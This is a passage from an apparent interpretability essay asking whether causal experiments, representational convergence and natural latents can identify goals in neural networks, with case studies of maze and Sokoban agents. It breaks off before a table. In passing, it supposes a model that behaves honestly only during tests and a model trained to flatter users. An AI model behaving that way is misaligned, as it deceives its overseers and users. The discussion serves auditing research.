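Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good descriptions of an SAE's latents show that the SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then tested whether each description could be used to pick out the tokens on which its latent was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions did about as well for random models as for trained ones. The descriptions did little better than chance only in a control condition where each token got new random input values every time it appeared.

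A likely explanation is that the text already has enough structure to produce clear latents. In a random network, a word normally has the same input values each time it appears, and traces of those values survive through the layers. An SAE can therefore have a clear latent for "serendipitous" even though the network has learned nothing about the word. But Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while those in random models kept responding to only one or a few.

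The stability of latents across SAE training runs distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than the quality of the latents' descriptions does. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents was much smaller, but many latents still got high-scoring descriptions.

Reappearance is still weaker evidence than agreement between different methods. All 96 SAEs had the same training objective, so they would tend to share any mistakes it encourages. For example, absorption reduces the loss in every run. A latent for "starts with S, except in 'short'" might therefore reappear every time and be what psychologists call a reliable but invalid measurement.

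### From universality to the Platonic representation

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which says that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, form in different networks. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) quotes their comparison with biology, where it might not make sense to study cells in general if the cells of every species had completely different parts. If universality were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

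Most of the early evidence that independent networks learn the same features came from networks that process images, many of which learn detectors for edges and curves. This is weak evidence that networks will share more abstract concepts. Edge detectors are close to the best way to summarise a small patch of almost any photograph, which helps explain why very different networks learn them. There may be nothing comparable that leads networks to share a particular concept of honesty.

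In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks with different training objectives and different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". To test this, they took captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each captioned image, they listed the ten most similar items according to each model and counted how many were on both lists. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest overlap score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement.

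They also explained why images and text might lead to the same representation. Imagine a world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one image and one sentence. Some training methods make two observations $a$ and $b$ similar according to how much more often they occur close together than they would by chance:

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If thunder and lightning each occur in 10% of short periods, and both occur in 5%, then $K$ is $\log 5$, or about 1.61. The calculation is the same for pictures of the storm and text about it, so an ideal learner trained on either would arrive at the same similarities.

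The argument strictly holds only if observations lose no information, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real ones do. A photograph, for example, can't easily show that someone believes in freedom of speech. They still expect convergence, because each extra task rules out some representations, larger networks are better at finding the best of those that remain, and training favours simple solutions. They don't expect specialised systems to converge in this way, since those may do better with shortcuts that are useful for only one task.

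### How much the models agree

Later research has weakened parts of this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Wide layers make unrelated representations look more alike on some measures, and deep models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images. If $\tau$ is a score that such shuffled pairs rarely exceed, the corrected score is

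$$s_{\rm cal} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. With a global measure of alignment, which compares the overall pattern of similarities, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. With a measure that counts shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models' representations are becoming more alike in which things are near each other but not in how far apart those things are.

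In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues doubt that even this agreement is very detailed. The original test used only 1,024 images, so the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car might be the only other vehicles. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle for a vision model, but captions about the same make for a language model. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, agreement between one pair of models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models of the same type stayed stable. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, which suggests that these models share broad categories.

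*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the most recent analysis, argues that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. The ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer together than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from the finer comparison. Gröger and colleagues' correction can also remove a real trend, because they applied it to the best match over all pairs of layers. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the global measure's trend with language-model size kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

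They also examined *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which found global agreement by linking all the items in a minimum spanning tree, the set of connections with the smallest total length. About 88% of the connections that the vision and language models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeated the local result.

The evidence supports some convergence on broad categories, but it is much weaker for finer distinctions. This is a problem for using convergence to find values, where small distinctions may matter most. For example, any model could easily have similar representations of "behaves honestly" and "behaves honestly during tests".

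### Natural latents

Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect convergence that isn't specific to neural networks. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that such agreement is guaranteed under certain conditions. Their "latents" are hidden variables in a model of the world, such as the temperature of a gas, and are unrelated to SAE latents.

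Suppose a model uses a latent $\Lambda$ to explain two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$, so $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so the remaining uncertainties $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$ are close to zero.

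Their worked example is a coin with an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because a person who knew it could learn nothing about the second batch from the first. The median result, which is whichever side came up more often, approximately satisfies redundancy. Before seeing any flips, a person has one bit of uncertainty about the first batch's median. After they see only the second batch, 0.058 bits remain on average, nearly all from coins that are close to fair.

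Their first theorem is that a latent satisfying mediation must determine any latent satisfying redundancy. Whatever explains the connection between the two batches must include any information that both contain. In this example, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

The median is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, but we couldn't predict that from knowing only that most flips were heads. The exact bias satisfies mediation but can't be recovered from one batch, because 1,000 flips determine it only to within about 0.03. A bias rounded to roughly that precision comes close to meeting both conditions. Rounding it further would make it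 easier to recover from one batch but would account for less of the shared information.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both batches, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of working out her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Bob's latent could be the complete record of either batch, since each record trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either batch alone, as redundancy requires. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

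### Whether a goal could be a natural latent

For goals, the two observations could be records of one agent's behaviour in two sets of CoinRun levels. Whether the agent's goal satisfies redundancy depends on the levels. Researchers can't identify the goal from levels with the coin in its usual place, but if the coin is elsewhere in both sets, either record may be enough. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide up the observations, so researchers can't use the theorem to choose which levels to compare.

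Mediation is harder to satisfy. Even if we know an agent's goal, watching it in one set of levels helps us predict what it will do in the next, because we also learn how skilful it is and what habits it has. The goal alone is therefore not a natural latent, although a description that also included the agent's skill and habits might be.

The first theorem still gives a realist some support, because it doesn't require the goal to satisfy mediation. If a goal can be recovered from each record separately, anything that fully explains the connection between the records must determine the goal. The network's weights are one such explanation (apart from any randomness in the game or the choice of moves), so the goal must be a function of the weights. But a reductionist would accept that too. The theorem doesn't imply that the function is simple or that any part of the network represents the goal.

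Many of the things people care about, such as friends and pain, are plausibly natural abstractions. People's values may not be, since two people can have the same concept of friendship and disagree about how much to sacrifice for it. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* considers the values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue, and guesses that the most natural abstraction is something like the "minimal latents" of those values, not the values themselves. If this is right, a model could learn a useful summary of human values that leaves out details people care about.

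### Shared reality or shared training data

A more mundane explanation for convergence is that the networks have similar training data and designs. People took the photographs and wrote the text that today's models learn from, mostly about things that interest people, at the scale at which people live. Much of it comes from the same internet. The networks also all tend towards simple solutions. They would be likely to learn similar concepts whether or not those concepts reflect structure that any intelligent system would discover. A network trained only on simulations of protein folding might organise its data very differently. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people.

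*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more philosophical objection. It accepts that different models may come to share a statistical model of what generates their observations, but it doesn't accept that this would reveal a single underlying reality. It argues that without a stronger account of what determines a representation's content, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlations for real representation. It suggests studying how models use their representations in particular tasks.

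The best reply is that human data itself depends on the world. People have a word for dogs partly because dogs share many properties, and a network that learns the word can use the same regularities. We can also explain why some concepts would be useful to any observer. Temperature is one example, because of a property of the gas itself. At equilibrium, the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas are nearly independent once the temperature is known, and either region is enough to estimate the temperature.

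This reply works well for temperature but doesn't show that most concepts in a language model are like temperature. Collecting more varied data would help, although people would still have chosen the instruments and decided what to record. For now, the evidence can't separate the two explanations, because nearly all the models researchers compare have learned from human data.

An auditor may not need to know why networks converge. If convergence depends on human data, it can still help with auditing models that learn from human data, but it might stop when developers change how they train models. A model that learned mostly from its own experiments could develop concepts that earlier models lack.

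### Why shared concepts don't imply shared goals

Two networks could represent the world in exactly the same way and still have different goals, just as two chess players can have identical concepts of checkmate and want opposite results. The arguments for convergence concern what a system needs to predict many things well, and an accurate model of chess is equally useful to both players.

Networks that represent similar things can have different goals. After training an agent to play CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained another with the coin occasionally out of place. The second agent probably needed to recognise much the same enemies, walls and obstacles as the first, but the two behaved as if they had different goals. Similarly, if two developers started from the same language model, and one trained a copy to flatter users while the other trained a copy to correct them, both copies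 could represent flattery very well.

Goals might converge for different reasons than representations do. Agents with many different goals would learn to avoid buzzsaws in CoinRun, because a dead agent can't reach anything. But this agreement comes from the rewards and the environment, and studies of images and captions don't measure it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the hypothesis in static data such as images and text, but have largely not explored it in models that predict the effects of actions. Even those models could agree about what each action would do but not about which action to take.

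## Whether causal experiments single out one description

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change part of the computation and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. But several different explanations can pass every such test.

### Information that a network ignores

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that takes three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum. The three neurons in its middle layer hold $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$, and the output copies only the second one. If the input is (1, 2, 3) and an experimenter changes the first neuron from 3 to 9, the output is still 6. So although a probe on the first neuron recovers $x+y$ perfectly, this doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then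 adds the third.

They found a similar gap in BERT, which they had trained to judge how pairs of sentences are logically related. The answer depends partly on how the sentences' grammatical objects are related, for example when one sentence has "odd idea" and the other has "idea". Probes could detect this relation at nearly every location they checked, but interventions changed the answer in the expected way at only a few of them.

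### Interchange interventions

These experiments rely on causal abstraction, a formal relation under which a simple algorithm counts as a correct high-level description of a network. Roughly, the algorithm is correct if changing one of its variables always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Geiger and colleagues test this by swapping values between inputs, which they call an interchange intervention:

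1. Write down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, such as "compute $S = x + y$, then output $S + z$".
2. Choose a part of the network, $L$, that might hold $S$.
3. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the value of $L$.
4. Run it on another input, the base, but replace $L$ with the recorded value partway through.
5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, giving $S$ the value it has for the source, and compare the two outputs.

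If the base is $(x, y, z)$ and the source is $(x', y', z')$, the network should now output $x' + y' + z$. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a more general requirement. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on one into interventions on the other. Then for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers,

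$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i)$$

Real networks rarely pass perfectly, so researchers usually report the share of swaps for which the two outputs match, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Swapping whole neurons is often too crude, because one neuron may carry parts of several variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory so that researchers can first convert activations into new coordinates, using a rule called an alignment map. They can then, for example, swap the sum of two neurons' activations and leave the difference unchanged.

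### A sum with two explanations

Consider another network that adds three numbers. Its hidden layer just stores them, so $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = y$ and $h_3 = z$, and its output is $h_1 + h_2 + h_3$. Here are two algorithms that might describe it:

- add $x$ and $y$, then add $z$
- add $y$ and $z$, then add the result to $x$

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (5, 2, 9) as the source, an experimenter tests the first algorithm by replacing $h_1 + h_2$ with its value from the source. The sum must rise from 3 to 7 while the difference between the two neurons stays the same, so each neuron rises by 2. To test the second algorithm, the experimenter does the same with $h_2 + h_3$, which must rise from 5 to 11.

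| Component swapped | Hidden layer afterwards | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| $h_1 + h_2$ | (3, 4, 3) | 10 | (5 + 2) + 3 = 10 |
| $h_2 + h_3$ | (1, 5, 6) | 12 | 1 + (2 + 9) = 12 |

The predictions are also correct for every other pair of inputs, and for swaps of the remaining variable in each algorithm. The experiments therefore confirm both algorithms equally well. They also confirm a much stranger one, which computes $(2x + 2y - z)/3$ and then adds $(x + y + 4z)/3$.

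The network adds all three numbers in a single step, so a better experiment on this layer wouldn't reveal which pair it adds first. The swaps would have shown that the unused neuron in the earlier network was unused, but they can't single out one algorithm from those that pass.

### Thousands of explanations for a small network

The sum network is artificial, but the problem also arises in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, including "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". The network was small enough for the team to search exhaustively for explanations.

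They began with circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways that fitted their activity. Then they worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

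Bigger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm.

These numbers are high partly because the task is easy. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives few chances to tell rival explanations apart. The numbers are also higher because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. When they trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, at least up to four gates. Richer tasks may therefore narrow the choice, but not necessarily to one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they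 found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### When the alignment map does the work

Most researchers use linear alignment maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test is nearly uninformative, because under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The most important conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the exact input and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

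The proof works because a complicated enough map can do all the computation itself. As long as the network produces different activations for different inputs, the map can identify the input from the activations, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and then choose new activations that lead to the right output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that maps like this can also be learned in practice. In one task, a network receives two pairs of objects and must detect when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A flexible non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. In another task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task checks the order of the names. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia models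 of every size tested.

In the network trained to compare pairs, linear maps fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. Non-linear maps fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so this difference disappeared.

A perfect map may exist even if no one can train it in practice. One algorithm, which copied the first object and did everything else in a single step, stayed at around 50% accuracy even with the flexible map, which Sutter and colleagues think was too small.

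Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem long before interpretability, arguing that if any mapping between states is allowed, almost any physical system implements almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings we allow, so a claim that it does is incomplete until someone specifies them.

### Ways to narrow the choice

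The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, and some evidence supports it. In the task with two pairs of objects, earlier researchers couldn't match the algorithm to separate groups of neurons, but rotating the coordinates made a match possible. As one of the Pythia models learned to handle sentences like the one about the mango, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with its ability, while the most flexible maps were almost perfectly accurate throughout.

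Linear maps can miss real structure, though. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence by using the size of an activation to mark each item's position, and a linear map can't separate items stored this way. Restricting the maps to linear ones also doesn't guarantee a single answer, because all three algorithms for the sum network, including the strange one, need only a rotation.

We could also require a map to work on new inputs, which is a version of the projection test for natural kinds. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that weren't in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. This requirement would have ruled out maps that merely memorised the names. But testing on new inputs can't distinguish between the two ordinary ways of adding three numbers, because both descriptions are accurate for every input.

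Causal experiments might single out one description if the network used the same quantities for a second output. Suppose the sum network also outputs $x + y$. Swapping $h_1 + h_2$ now gives outputs of 10 and 7, both of which the first algorithm predicts. The second algorithm's only variables are $x$ and $y + z$, which don't determine $x + y$. Adding $y$ as a third variable could fix this, but the first algorithm needs only two. This may be partly why Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations in networks that had learned several gates.

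That argument already relies on a preference for simpler descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend such a preference by treating good explanations as compressions that help people understand. Simplicity counts against $(2x + 2y - z)/3$. It can even justify choosing an algorithm that fits slightly less well. If a network gives a wrong answer for one pair of objects, an algorithm with that exception built in will fit perfectly, but the simpler one lets us say that the network made a mistake. Simplicity doesn't help us choose between the two ordinary ways of adding three numbers, though, because they are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity couldn't pick out one explanation of their networks, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it involves one more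 node.

Perhaps we don't need to choose one description. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists, similarly, study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which level is the real one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think instead that each network has one underlying explanation, and that a faithful account has to match the activations at every layer as well as the outputs. By that standard, the best description of the original sum network is that it stores three numbers and adds them all at once, because someone who knew only that $x + y = 3$ and $z = 3$ couldn't work out the activations.

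Under so strict a standard, an account of a large network would have to recover every activation, which would make it about as complicated as the network. A useful explanation has to leave something out, and researchers have to decide what. Pluralism seems right about the two sums, which predict the same result for every swap. It is less reassuring when two explanations assign different roles to the same neuron, because they may fit every test so far and still predict different results when someone edits the neuron or tries an unfamiliar input.

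### Saying which interventions a claim covers

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers making an interpretability claim should state what quantity it is about, which interventions it covers and which alternatives the evidence can't rule out. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new way of tricking the model.

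A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt is stronger still. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims very hard to establish, although researchers have one advantage over doctors because they can rerun a network on exactly the same input.

Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They had to judge many claims by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings.

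For the sum network, a pragmatist could reasonably object that none of this matters if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. But an explanation that works on the cases tested may fail on new ones. Joshi and colleagues point out that edits to what a model "knows" can stop working when someone rephrases the question. They compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. A developer who relies on an explanation after a model's release needs to know which untried experiments would reveal a hidden difference of this kind.

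### What steering shows about a goal

Even if steering a model along some direction makes it pursue an outcome much more often, that direction may not be the model's goal.

The sum network shows what is wrong with that inference. Adding 6 to $h_1$ raises the output by 6, and so does adding 2 to every neuron. Someone who saw only the output couldn't tell these interventions apart, even though the first changes only the stored value of $x$ and the second changes all three numbers. More generally, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in the activations affect the output. If $v_0$ is a direction that has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then for any steering vector $v$

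$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

In the sum network, $v = (2, 2, 2)$ and $v_0 = (4, -2, -2)$ add up to $(6, 0, 0)$.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different directions can steer a language model towards nearly the same behaviour. They steered a Llama model and a Qwen model towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, then added random directions perpendicular to the steering vector. The additions barely changed how classifiers scored the resulting text for each trait. The average effect sizes were 0.12 and 0.13, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

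However, the added directions did affect the models' output. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector of the same length as the steering vector and measured the change in the models' raw output scores. For formality, the random vector moved Qwen's scores by 40.9, compared with 43.7 for the steering vector. So the experiments are weak evidence that different steering vectors are equivalent, but they suggest that measuring one trait isn't enough to identify a direction.

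Joshi and colleagues call what steering finds a "control handle". A steering vector might act on something downstream of a goal, just as a passenger who grabs the steering wheel can change where a car goes even though the driver's destination isn't stored in the wheel. The vector might also mix several concepts, or work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. To show that a direction is a unit the model uses, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that its effects carry over to new kinds of input, that it affects little else, and that it combines predictably with other interventions.

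An interchange intervention can be a better test because it uses activations the network itself produced. Suppose an agent heads for a red door in one run and a blue door in another. If a component holds the goal, copying its activation from the second run into the first should send the agent to the blue door and make it look for a way around anything blocking that door. If several directions in activation space pass this test equally well, researchers should report that and treat what the directions have in common as the candidate for the goal.

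But this test works only for goals that vary from one input to another, such as a target a user names in a prompt. The CoinRun agent tended to go right in every level. If some component held that goal, its value would be the same in every level, so swapping it between levels would change nothing. To test a goal that stays constant, researchers have to steer the network, remove the suspected component or insert activations from a copy trained differently. Each method can put the network in a state it would never reach on its own, so the experiment may reveal more about that state than about the goal.

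## Searches for goals inside trained agents

Small agents that move around a grid are good subjects for causal experiments on goals because researchers can see what the agent is heading for, move it elsewhere, and examine nearly every part of its network. Since 2023, several teams have searched such agents for goals, or at least for plans.

The properties that should cluster under "has goal $G$" suggest four things for a team to demonstrate about a structure inside such a network:

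- Decoding. Someone who sees only the network's internals can tell what the agent is heading for.
- Control. Changing the structure changes the agent's behaviour.
- Retargeting. After the change, the agent uses the same skills to reach a different outcome.
- Stability. The structure plays the same role in situations unlike those in training.

Retargeting is the most informative of these. If an edit has changed an agent's goal, the agent should navigate to the new target from any starting point, going round any walls in between. A change in behaviour alone is weaker evidence, because almost any edit that disturbs a network will cause one, and a well-aimed edit might make an agent turn left instead of right without changing its goal.

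### Telling a goal from a belief

Most interpretability tools look for concepts, but finding a concept isn't enough to identify a goal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that the concept "earthquake" could be active whether a system believes an earthquake has happened or has an earthquake as its goal. He therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which explains a network in terms of its attitudes, such as believing or wanting, towards whole propositions. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, he allows "generalised" attitudes that even a thermostat can have.

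His long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. In his chess example, the log lists the goal of winning, a judgement (with 0.8 confidence) that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

Chalmers says researchers can work out what an internal state represents either from the information it carries, such as whether it is active when a cat is present, or from how the system uses it. Probes rely on information, which suits beliefs because researchers can train a probe on facts they already know, such as where the pieces are on a board. Chalmers doubts that this method extends easily to goals, because researchers would already need to know the system's goals to train the probe.

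An agent that seeks cheese, one that avoids it and one that ignores it could all represent the cheese's location in the same way. A probe would then produce the same result for all three, and telling them apart would require an experiment on how each agent uses the location.

Tsvetkov's *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* raises three objections to Chalmers's proposal. The first is that a network may store separate concepts that only the probe combines into a proposition. For example, a language model that reads "Bob lives in Peru" seems to put matching tags on "Bob" and "Peru", but Tsvetkov argues that two tagged concepts are not a single representation of where Bob lives. The second is that there may be no reliable way to match internal states to attitudes, because one direction can contribute to many attitudes and one attitude can involve many directions.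 The third is that a thought log could be endless, because a system that believes $p$ is arguably disposed to believe "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$.

The third objection is much weaker for goals than for beliefs. Wanting tea doesn't mean wanting "tea or poison", so a log of goals could be short. The first objection also seems too strict for most purposes. If later layers use the tags to pair the right person with the right country, the network has combined the information well enough for us to predict its answers. The second objection is the most serious, and it applies particularly to large language models, since a small agent with one task has fewer attitudes to confuse.

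### The maze and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find and change a goal in a network. The network came from earlier research on goal misgeneralisation. During training, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner.

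The network processes the maze in channels, which are grids of activations whose layout roughly matches that of the maze. In one layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese, with high activations near its location. The team then left the cheese where it was and wrote a high value into these channels near another square, as if the cheese were there.

The agent often went to the chosen square. The team measured this as the probability that the agent would follow the path to the square, adjusted for the path's length. In mazes 13 squares wide, this score averaged 0.647 across all open squares when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit.

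Changing one channel made the network use its maze-solving ability for a new end. This is good evidence of retargeting, and roughly what a believer in a goal slot would predict. But the retargeting was only partial. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other ways of seeking cheese that they hadn't found, so removing the goal would require finding those too.

The edits also affected only the agent's tendency to go to the cheese. Its tendency to go to the top-right corner doesn't depend on where the cheese is, so it must come from somewhere else in the network. An agent with two such tendencies, each stronger in some mazes than in others, fits shard theory better than the idea that a single slot holds the agent's goal.

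The 11 channels contain a location, which the network gets from the picture of the maze. The location becomes a target because of how the later layers respond to it. The researchers could change which square the agent treated as having cheese, but this doesn't show that they could have made the agent seek something other than cheese, or run away from cheese.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, takes much more foresight than getting through a maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push against a wall can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that plays Sokoban well. The DRC has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. It carries a memory from one move to the next, and the version researchers usually study runs its three layers three times before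 each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a network really plans. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained a probe to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. The probe's only input was the 32 activations for that square, and it had just 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle on its own. It predicted the pushes far better than a similar probe that took the board as input.

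Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the researchers could watch these paths change as the network ran. In one level, the network first extended a short route to a target, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. Changing the plan inside the network also changed what the agent did.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found much the same in a DRC they had trained themselves. Their probe predicted the direction of box pushes up to about 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before doing anything irreversible. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so it was apparently using the extra steps to plan.

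To test causation, the researchers edited the agent's activations on difficult levels to make a box go a different way. The box went in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were probably cases where that push would have got the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

### How the network builds a plan

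The same group then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that individual channels store the plan, so no probe was needed. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from that square. They labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Some of these hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

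A plan develops in four overlapping stages:

1. Where the picture shows a box or a target, the network switches on path channels in the squares nearby.
2. It extends these paths a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
3. Walls produce negative values. If a path runs into one, the negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow.
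4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

Several experiments support this account. When the researchers erased the information the path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. When they made the negative values at one wall positive, the plan went through the wall. They also found path channels and the same ways of extending and choosing paths in four more networks, each trained from different starting weights.

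The account doesn't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan. But it is about as close as anyone has come to explaining how a network trained only by reward selects its actions. Ngo and colleagues left open how far networks without a separate planner plan implicitly in their weights, and this work shows that at least one type of network clearly does.

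### Whether a plan is a goal

A plan is a sequence of actions and a goal is an outcome, so finding a plan isn't the same as finding a goal. A driver can follow a list of turns without knowing where it leads. If a road is closed, the list becomes useless, but a driver who knows the destination can find another way.

The Sokoban agent seems to be directed by more than its current plan. In the 2024 experiments, when the team pushed the network towards a worse plan and then stopped editing, it usually made a better plan and followed that instead. If the plan were all that directed the agent, it should have carried on with the worse one. But the team edited only one square at a time, so the activations for other squares still held parts of the old plan. The network may instead have been restoring that plan, not working out again how to reach its goal.

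Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes for things closer to a goal, such as which target the agent would fill next. These did much worse than the probe for box pushes. The table gives each probe's accuracy (an F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, with 100 as the maximum) and how often an edit based on it had the intended effect:

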